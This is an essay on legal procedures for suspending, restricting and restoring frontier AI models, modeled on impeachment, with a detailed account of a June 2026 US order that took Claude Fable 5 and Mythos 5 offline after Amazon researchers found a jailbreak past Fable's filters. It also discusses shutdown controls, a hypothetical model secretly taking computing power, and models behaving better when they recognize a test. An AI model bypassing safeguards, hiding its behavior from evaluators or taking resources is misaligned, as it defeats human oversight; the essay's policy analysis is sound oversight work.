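An expiry date does little to limit a suspension if the same official can keep extending it. Judge Newman's suspension had an end date each time, but she was still suspended three years later.

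Comparing costs would not prevent this. In the earlier invented example, two weeks offline cost $200 million if the model is safe, and two weeks online cost $5 billion if it is dangerous. If neither figure changed, the threshold would stay at about 4 percent, and the regulator could renew the order forever on the original evidence. But the cost of a suspension probably rises as customers leave. If a later two-week period offline cost $1 billion, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent, and if it cost $5 billion, to 50 percent. Once nearly all of a company's customers have left, a suspension has almost the same effect as a withdrawal.

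The law should therefore require more evidence for each extension and give the decision to someone who did not issue the first order. After 90 days, the government should have to meet the standard for withdrawal even if it asks only for more time. The 737 MAX would still have stayed grounded until it was safe to fly. Boeing accepted the grounding, and a company should be free to agree to a longer suspension while it works on a fix. If Boeing had objected, the government could easily have met a high standard by citing two similar crashes and an uncorrected design flaw.

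A regulator might also let an order expire and issue a new one the next day. To prevent this, all suspensions of the same model over the same danger should count toward the 90 days, including suspensions of a new version with only minor changes. A second order would need the reviewer's approval in advance unless it was based on an incident that happened after the first order.

Newman's case raises a harder problem for this design, because a judge can frustrate an inquiry into her health by refusing tests. A company that expects its model back in two weeks similarly has a reason to withhold logs until the deadline passes. The two-week period should pause while a company withholds evidence that the reviewer has ordered it to produce. The reviewer must decide what the company has to hand over, because a regulator with that power could prolong the suspension by making overly broad requests.

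### Political misuse

A low threshold makes it easier to suspend a model for a bad reason, and Neuman's history of state impeachments gives good reason to worry about this. In New York in 1913, the Tammany Hall political machine impeached Governor William Sulzer in revenge for his turn to reform. North Carolina's House impeached Governor William Holden in December 1870, after he had used the militia against the Ku Klux Klan. The lieutenant governor took over before the trial began, so Holden's enemies achieved their main aim, removing him from power, months before the Senate convicted him.

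In South Korea, the opposition-controlled National Assembly impeached Lee Jin-sook, the head of the broadcasting regulator, two days after she took office in the summer of 2024. The impeachment failed when the Constitutional Court split four to four, but she had been suspended for almost six months by the time she returned to work.

The 14-day limit removes most of that advantage, but an official could still time an order to ruin a product launch or keep a company from winning a government contract. The need for outside confirmation would help, provided the official cannot choose or dismiss the evaluators. Testing rival models would also help, because a government that suspended one company's model over a weakness it had ignored in three others would have trouble defending the order at a hearing five days later.

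Congress could also make the government pay a company's losses when a court finds that an official acted in bad faith. Paying for every mistaken suspension would be unwise. With a threshold of 4 percent, most suspended models will turn out to have been safe, and an agency that had to pay for each one would soon wait for certainty before acting.

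## Removal, lesser measures and return to service

When the Senate convicts an official, removal is automatic, and senators choose only whether to add a ban on future federal office. An AI regulator could choose from many more measures, because a provider can slow a model down, switch off one of its functions or go back to an earlier version. Removing a model for good is harder, since its provider can rename it, modify it or build a successor from it.

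### The penalties in an impeachment

The Constitution does not specify how the Senate should vote on disqualification. Cole and Garvey trace the separate vote to 1862, when the Senate removed West Humphreys, a federal judge who had become a Confederate judge without resigning his seat. The Senate has since required only a simple majority for disqualification, though it is unclear what justifies this beyond custom. The lower requirement mattered for Judge Archbald, whom the Senate disqualified in 1913 by 39 votes to 35.

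A removed official can return to public office unless the Senate also disqualifies them. The House impeached Judge Alcee Hastings after a jury had acquitted him of a criminal charge based on much of the same conduct. He argued that this put him on trial twice for one offense, but the Senate rejected the argument and removed him in 1989. It did not disqualify him, and Florida voters later elected him to the House.

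The Senate cannot sentence a convicted official to a fine, a suspension or a reprimand instead of removal. Outside impeachment, either chamber can censure an official, or formally state its disapproval, by simple majority. Censuring a president has no legal effect. The Senate censured Andrew Jackson in 1834 over the removal of federal deposits from the Bank of the United States. Jackson kept his office and his policy, and three years later a friendlier Senate struck the censure from its records. In 1842 the House endorsed a committee report condemning President John Tyler, who had vetoed a tariff bill over a policy disagreement, as presidents now routinely do.

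A senator who thinks the misconduct is proved but removal is too harsh has to either acquit or vote for a penalty that seems excessive. The federal judiciary has more choices when it disciplines its own members. A judicial council can temporarily stop assigning new cases to a judge, or reprimand the judge privately or publicly. AI law should give regulators a similar range of measures, so that they do not have to choose between ignoring a moderate danger and shutting down a whole model.

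### Measures short of a shutdown

O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a set of such measures in *Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model already in use after discovering a danger. They based the idea partly on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. The table adapts their list.

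| Measure | Example | Where it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block an account, or serve only approved customers | Misuse by people the provider can identify | Attackers can take over approved accounts |
| Slow the model | Cap the number of requests per hour | Harm that depends on volume, such as mass disinformation | One dangerous answer may be enough |
| Restrict a function | Filter answers about pathogens, or remove web access | A danger confined to one ability | Users may find a way around the filter |
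| Restrict uses | Prohibit use in high-stakes applications | Failures that are dangerous only in some settings | The provider may not know what customers are doing |
| Use an earlier version | Move customers to the previous model | A fault that is new in the latest version | The earlier version may share the fault |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market | A serious danger with an unknown cause | Harmless uses stop too |

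Partial measures change when a regulator should suspend a model. In the invented example above, suspending a safe model costs $200 million and leaving a dangerous one running costs $5 billion. Suppose the provider could instead disable one function, which would cost $20 million if the model were safe and prevent four-fifths of the harm if it were dangerous. At a 10 percent probability of danger, this restriction has an expected cost of $118 million, compared with $180 million for suspension and $500 million for doing nothing. The restriction is the best choice when the probability of danger is between about 0.5 and 15 percent. Without that option, the regulator should suspend the model whenever the probability is above about 4 percent.

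The result depends on how much harm the restriction would prevent. If it prevented only half, its expected cost would be $268 million, and suspension would be better. A regulator should therefore choose a partial measure only when someone can explain why the danger lies within the part being restricted. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company considers keeping its model available to a few approved customers, but shuts it down completely after realizing that attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

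The AI Kill Switch Act uses the same phrase for its "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The U.S. House of Representatives text lists slowing a system, restricting a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving work to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring companies to build all of these controls. The mandatory controls are the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. A company could comply without being able to disable one function on its own, so in an emergency the secretary might have to stop the whole model. Congress could prevent this by requiring the full range of controls.

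### Waymo on California's freeways

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways but let them continue carrying passengers on city streets. Waymo had already paused freeway service in May, after several of its cars drove into construction zones. It then updated its software during a six-week recall. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days.

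The fix did not prevent further incidents. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. The DMV's restriction took effect on November 11. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and required Waymo to demonstrate effective corrective action before it would lift the restriction.

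Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and that its cars hit nothing. It also claims 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The order could still be justified if that figure is right, because a car that is safer than a human driver on average can still be unusually dangerous to a road crew.

The restriction suits this danger because it is easy to tell whether a car is on a freeway. City streets have construction zones too, so the DMV presumably thought mistakes there would be less serious, perhaps because the cars travel more slowly. The uses of a general-purpose AI model are harder to separate. A request to find a flaw in a program may look the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker, so a filter that blocks one will often block the other.

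The order also leaves Waymo a way to show that it has fixed the problem. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the order covers driverless testing as well as passenger service, but Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. An order suspending an AI model should likewise let evaluators keep using it in isolation. Otherwise, the company may be unable to produce the evidence it needs to return the model to service.

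Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in other states, although California had no power to require this. This was sensible, since a car that misreads a road closure in California might do the same in Arizona.

### What an order has to cover

People would recognize a removed judge who returned to the bench under a new name, but they might not recognize a removed model if its provider offered the same weights as a different product. An order that named only Claude Fable 5, for example, could have left the same weights in service as Claude Mythos 5.

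An order should cover derivatives, the models that a company makes by further training, compressing or otherwise modifying the original weights. A regulator can identify a file by its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash is good evidence of which weights a company has preserved, but changing a single number in the weights would produce a different hash and almost the same model, which an order listing only the exact files would not cover. Perez notes that S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to be able to shut down every derivative under its control. The AI Kill Switch Act does not specify whether an order against one version applies to others built from it.

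Successors are a harder problem because a company may train a new model from scratch with much of the same data and methods, so the fault could reappear. Requiring each successor to pass a test for the original fault before release is a better equivalent of disqualification than banning every successor. A ban would be like disqualifying the whole company, and it would also block a version that had fixed the problem. The same test should apply to older models. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company shuts down a model that secretly took computing power from other users, and refuses to bring back any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same.

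An order should specify at least the following:

| Part of the order | What to specify |
|---|---|
| Version | The version number and every name under which the provider offers it |
| Weights | The exact files and everyone known to hold copies, including cloud companies |
| Derivatives | Models made from those weights, unless the provider shows that the fault is gone |
| Successors | The test that new models must pass, and when the requirement ends |
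| Uses | The functions, customers and places affected, and whether internal use must stop |
| Work under way | The agents to halt and the instructions to cancel |

The last row matters because a running agent depends on more than its model. Perez identifies six places to intervene: the model, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Stopping the model does not cancel a purchase or a database change that the agent has already requested. The server running the agent may also belong to a different company, which would need its own instructions.

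### Evidence, dependent users and public copies

Deleting a hosted model's weights would prevent its return even if the company later won an appeal, and would stop investigators from testing their explanation of what went wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act sensibly requires a company to preserve the weights and telemetry (records of how the system was operating). It should also cover the model's instructions, tools and safety filters, because investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident without them. Perez warns that cutting the power could damage the logs, so an order should require the company to copy them first if there is time.

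Keeping the weights creates a risk of theft. For a very dangerous model, the company could keep a few encrypted copies that it could open only with the help of an independent custodian. A court could allow deletion once all appeals had ended and investigators no longer needed the model.

Shutting down a model also harms people who rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that few other products depended on either by then. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many businesses have built into their own products. They recommend arranging fallbacks in advance with customers who have safety-critical uses, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also suggest that service contracts allow for emergency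 shutdowns, so that a company does not rush a dangerous model back into service to avoid penalties for the interruption.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary would have to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown controls. The clause on emergency orders does not repeat this requirement. An order could be proportionate to the incident and still harm a hospital that relies on the model, so Congress should require the secretary both to keep emergency orders proportionate and to consider the disruption they would cause.

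O'Brien and colleagues consider most of their measures unenforceable for open-weight models. An order against the companies that host such a model would still have some effect, because many users would find it inconvenient to run a large model themselves. An order could also bind the websites that distribute weights, but Perez surveyed forty instruments and found none addressed to them. Before issuing either kind of order, a regulator should estimate how much harm would continue through private copies, since harm the order cannot prevent does not help justify it.

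### Conditions for returning a model to service

Perez writes that existing rules on stopping AI systems "almost entirely neglect" a structured return to service. The AI Kill Switch Act also has no clause on lifting an order. A company that fixed the fault on day 70, after its deadline for going to court, could still ask the secretary to lift the order, but the bill sets no standard or deadline for deciding the request.

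When a short emergency suspension expires, the company should be able to return its model to service without meeting conditions. Conditions are appropriate once a judge or independent board has upheld the evidence of danger. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing, ideally with outside evaluators, and an "extremely high bar" for returning a model to service if it has proved capable of catastrophic failure. If no reliable fix exists, they would consider decommissioning the model.

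The company should first explain the cause of the fault, or show that its safeguards would contain the danger even if the cause remains unknown. Outside evaluators should then test the fix on situations the company did not use when designing it, because a system can learn to handle the examples its engineers chose and still fail on a slightly different one. Waymo's summer update was meant to improve how its cars handled construction and closures, but three of them drove into a closure in November.

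The number of tests matters too. If a model passes 12 independent tests, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 22 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 times, they need about 3,000 passes in a row. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. Both calculations assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better when it recognizes a test.

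A gradual return can provide the remaining evidence at lower risk. Suppose a model handles 10 million requests a day and still causes a serious incident once in every million, or ten a day at full service. If the provider restores only 1 percent of the traffic, it should expect one incident every ten days. A first week without incidents would prove little, since the chance of that is about 50 percent. After 30 days the chance of seeing none falls to 5 percent, and users will have suffered about three incidents instead of 300. The provider also has to be able to detect incidents when they happen, and should suspend the model again if the original fault returns.

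The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set a similar mixture of conditions when it let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. It required new flight-control software and additional pilot training, and it kept the power to approve each newly built plane itself instead of leaving that to Boeing.

The company should know these conditions when the suspension is upheld, and the regulator should have to answer an application to return within a fixed time. California has given no date for finishing its review of Waymo. For a frontier model, the regulator could have ten working days to accept the company's evidence or identify what is missing, and the company could appeal to the judge or board that upheld the suspension. The regulator could ask for more time if the evaluators needed it to finish their tests, but it should not be able to add conditions unless they found a new danger.

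## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced a frontier model out of service for the first time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. No statute written for AI covered the situation, so officials had to improvise most of what impeachment procedures settle in advance.

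### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable 5 was the public version, with stricter filters than Mythos 5. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said that government officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved it. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had pressed for emergency export controls before the launch, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

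Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's filters, and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

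Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early on Friday in which the government failed to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties.

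Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing the letter would have this effect. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. On June 26, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved users. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and it returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).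 The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version on Saturday, June 13. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a trusted partner had got past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or pull the model, Amodei declined, and the government acted "reluctantly". Another source told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

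Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tried Amazon's examples on other models, and several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested on that task could do the same.

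Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had given her the report, but she was judging the evidence directly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, though most of them presumably had not tested the bypass.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things, Anthropic about what Amazon's researchers had obtained and the government about what else the same weakness might release. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, so the filters were the main thing keeping Mythos's abilities from the public. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

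Invented numbers can illustrate how much Anthropic's comparison should count. Suppose officials began with a 10 percent chance that the bypass opened up abilities special to Mythos. Suppose also that weaker models had a 30 percent chance of matching everything Amazon happened to obtain if the bypass did open up such abilities, and a 95 percent chance if it did not. Once weaker models have matched the results, the probability of a dangerous bypass falls to about 3 percent, just below the 4 percent threshold for suspension in the earlier example.

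But if Amazon's researchers tried only easy tasks, weaker models would probably have matched the results whether or not there was a danger. Raising the 30 percent to 80 percent leaves the probability of danger at about 9 percent, enough to justify a suspension. Anthropic's comparison is therefore good evidence only if Amazon also tried harder tasks and failed. Anthropic also had the reassuring evidence that its staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the release without finding a method that worked broadly.

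The government has disclosed much less about its evidence. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, so any testing of the bypass before the order must have been quick, though officials may well have run useful tests.

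The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer filters by design. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan add that the government had approved a list of 111 trusted organizations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Suspected Chinese access would be a reason to control who uses Mythos, but it is a poor reason to take Fable away from the public.

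The models' return does not settle which side was right about the danger. Fable came back with a stronger filter, so its return is weak evidence about whether the old one was adequate. The new filter doesn't prove that the flaw was serious either, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had every reason to build whatever would get its product back. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Anthropic reports that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap. The public had used Fable 5 for less than four days before the shutdown, so the lack of a known attack in that time proves very little.

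### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export controls cover software and technical information as well as goods that leave the country. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, this counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. It has mostly used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

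Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first is a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. It is an awkward basis for an order against foreign nationals from every country, most of whom have no connection to Chinese or Russian military intelligence. The second is a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

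A larger problem is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would affect some of Anthropic's foreign employees and almost none of its customers.
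- **Dangerous answers.** The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Some of a model's answers might qualify. To ban all foreign use on this ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not hold such answers back.
- **Any use of the model.** This is what the order seems to restrict, and it has the weakest support. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not go that far.

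Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the export-control bureau explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Someone using Fable sends a prompt and gets a reply without seeing the weights, the design or the source code.

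The government's best answer may be distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. A determined foreign company might extract much of a model's ability this way without access to its weights. The essay responds by analogy that engineers can sometimes work backward from an ordinary finished program to its source code, but the rules still do not treat sharing the finished program with a foreigner inside the country as a deemed export.

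The analogy is imperfect because distillation may be much more practical than reconstructing source code. But that risk would be a better reason to limit how many questions one customer can ask than to forbid a German engineer from asking any. Lutnick's order worked but may have exceeded his authority. He probably could have lawfully issued an order that covered only the weights, though it would have been nearly useless.

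The order ended before any court ruled on that. Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 and asked a federal judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

### The order compared with impeachment

| Part | Impeachment | The June 2026 order |
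|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Written articles alleging specific acts | Possible use by foreign military intelligence, without supporting facts |
| Accuser and judge | The House accuses and the Senate decides | The Commerce Secretary did both, at the president's direction |
| Standard of proof | Each senator's own | None stated |
| Votes | A majority, then two-thirds | None |
| Hearing | A summons, a written answer and a trial | Phone calls on the day of the order |
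| Review | Almost none | Uncertain, and no ruling before the order ended |
| Duration | No suspension before conviction, then permanent removal | Immediate, "until further notice" |
| Return | By a new election or appointment, unless disqualified | After a technical fix and three commitments |

The order falls furthest short of impeachment on the clarity of its grounds. Lutnick's letter concerned foreign military intelligence, officials told reporters about a jailbreak, and anonymous sources cited suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Each of these dangers has a different remedy. A judge facing articles of impeachment knows which acts to answer for, but Anthropic had to work out from phone calls and press reports what to fix.

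On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing information: the evidentiary threshold behind the decision, the factual basis for the military-intelligence finding, and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them by the same standard.

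Amazon acted more like the judges who reported Porteous than like the House, because it supplied evidence but did not decide whether to bring charges. An informant with a commercial interest can still be right, and Amazon's investment in Anthropic gave it a reason not to harm the company. But nobody independent of the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had to confirm the evidence before Lutnick acted on it. Kessler testified that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one.

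Restoring the models seems to have taken more agreement than suspending them. According to Axios, the heads of various agencies approved Anthropic's changes one by one before the release. Any agency that still had doubts could therefore prolong the suspension by asking for another fix. Impeachment instead favors leaving the official in place.

Neither the order nor the Constitution's text on impeachment states a standard of proof. But convicting an official on a weak case still requires persuading dozens of senators, while suspending the models required persuading only Lutnick and the president.

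The conditions for restoring the models went beyond fixing the fault that led to the suspension. Lutnick's letter of June 30, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) analyzes, listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also announced that it would give the government early access to some future models and computing power for its research.

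Some of these promises may be good policy. But only the first is obviously connected to the bypass, and Anthropic made all of them while its best products were offline. The Senate cannot acquit a judge on the condition that he consult the government about future rulings. A regulator that can end a suspension in exchange for unrelated concessions has a reason to start one on weak evidence.

### The case for acting quickly

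The best defense of the order is that Lutnick could reverse it, but not a cyberattack. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. If Amazon's technique had worked more broadly than its report showed, criminals might have found it within days, and arguing first would have given them more time. Suspending a hosted model for a weekend costs money, but the provider can restore it afterward.

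The blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of the order, concludes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real jailbreak, but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down when the government asked. He also argues that the White House needs the power to demand a takedown when it has a good reason, and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency.

This defense justifies the first few days of the suspension much better than the next two weeks. Independent evaluators could have quickly checked Anthropic's central claim that weaker models could produce the same results. Under the two-stage design suggested earlier, the order would have lapsed on Sunday evening, June 14, unless outside evaluators had confirmed a serious danger. Anthropic could also have had a decision from a judge or independent board by the following Friday. If the evaluators had found that the bypass reached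 further than Amazon's report suggested, the suspension could have continued on much stronger grounds.

Many critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right. But the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 that month, so it was not worried about Anthropic alone. Still, GPT-5.6 had not yet been released, while the government threatened to prosecute Anthropic over a model already in use. The public evidence does not establish that the government meant to punish Anthropic, but the order gave no facts that would help rule it out.

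The suspension also cut off foreign governments and companies that had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau's warning that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". An order limited to Fable, or to specific organizations suspected of links to China, would have avoided much of this damage.

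The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) proposes three limits on future orders. The government would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and let the order expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The notice to Congress would have been useful in June, but the 30-day limit would have changed little because Lutnick withdrew the order after 18 days. Requiring ongoing harm seems too strict, since officials would have to wait until someone had used a bypass to hurt people. A better test would be a finding of serious and imminent danger, confirmed by someone outside the agency.

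### Whether stricter rules would have stopped the models

An impeachment-style rule would almost certainly have left both models running. Neither model had done anything like a high crime, since Fable answered requests that its filters should have caught. The officials' complaint about Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" is closer to a charge of neglect, and Iredell thought that poor judgment was not grounds for removing a president. Two-thirds of a panel would probably not have voted to suspend the models on Amazon's report alone, because so many security experts doubted the danger.

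The procedure would also have been too slow. Trump's second impeachment was among the quickest, yet the verdict came a month after the House vote. Anthropic had a new classifier ready in less than three weeks. If it had worked as quickly without a suspension, the flaw would have been fixed before the verdict. Keeping Fable available in the meantime would have been better than suspending it if the bypass was minor, but would have left the model available to attackers if the bypass was serious.

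The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have stopped the models either, even though its lead sponsor cited this case. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems in the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents, and future cases in which a model "goes rogue or has insufficient guardrails". But weak guardrails are not among the four incidents the bill covers. Nobody reported deaths or large losses, and neither model hid anything from a monitor. Fable did not pursue a goal of its own when it answered the researchers' requests.

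The sabotage clause fits the case only slightly better. The government might argue that Anthropic interfered with a shutdown instruction by ignoring the 90-minute deadline, but it is doubtful that a phone call citing no law counts as a "lawful instruction". Anthropic complied within five hours of receiving the formal letter. The bill's exclusion for structured testing might also cover the discovery by Amazon's researchers, because they were stress-testing the model.

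The bill mentions misuse in one place. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires controls on particular accounts and patterns of use, and these also apply to violations of law or of the terms of service. Such controls would be a sensible tool against a jailbreak because they can block the people exploiting a flaw without cutting off everyone else. But the secretary could use the emergency power to order such a suspension only after a covered incident.

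Lieu had also signed the June 18 letter asking Lutnick about evidentiary thresholds and criteria for return. The bill he introduced five weeks later sets neither, so a secretary using it would still have to devise both. It would, however, let a company go to court and require a report to Congress, neither of which the June order provided for.

Congress could add a fifth trigger for a reproducible bypass that gives users a serious ability to cause harm. Four criteria that Anthropic has proposed for scoring jailbreaks could help define it: how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. Lawmakers should be careful with the first, which Anthropic has an interest in promoting because it would have favored Fable in June. If regulators compare each model with its current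 rivals, several companies could release equally dangerous models and each could argue that its own added nothing. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed list of abilities that they update in public.

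## Standing and due process when the accused is an AI system

Impeachment assumes an accused person who can answer the charges. When the accused is an AI model, other people have to answer for it, and they are defending their own interests. American law treats a model as a product that belongs to someone, so Claude Fable 5 could not fight the June 2026 order in court, though Anthropic could have and one of its customers did.

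### What an official has and a model lacks

In law, a model has none of the protections or interests of an impeached official, though its developer usually has something equivalent.

| What an impeached official has | The model's position | Who has an equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the charges | Nobody has to notify it | The developer |
| Lawyers | It cannot be a client | The developer |
| A written answer | It can write one, but no court has to accept it | The developer |
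| Witnesses | It cannot call or question them | The developer, and sometimes users |
| A reputation | It has no legal interest in its own name | The developer, which owns the brand |
| An office | It holds none | The developer, which has revenue at stake |

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take life, liberty or property from any "person" without due process of law. Courts count corporations as persons for this purpose but have not done the same for AI systems. A model also lacks standing, the legal capacity to appear in a case and assert rights of its own. Congress could probably grant it standing by statute. In 2004 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit brought in the name of the world's whales and dolphins over Navy sonar because no statute let animals sue, but it thought the Constitution would allow Congress to pass one.

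State legislatures are moving the other way. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would declare AI systems non-conscious, deny them legal personhood or take related steps. It lists four as passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's as pending in late June. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March. The sponsor, Representative Cody Maynard, said AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems personhood and also declare them "nonsentient".

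These laws would make little difference to a suspension, because models had no rights for the states to take away, and a federal regulator would act under federal law anyway.

### The rights of developers and users

The developer owns the weights and has contracts to supply the model to customers. A suspension lets the developer keep the weights but stops it from earning money from them. The First Amendment clearly protects a company's own statements, so the government may not shut down a model because its maker criticized the president. Courts have not settled whether the model's output is also protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to treat a chatbot's replies as protected speech.

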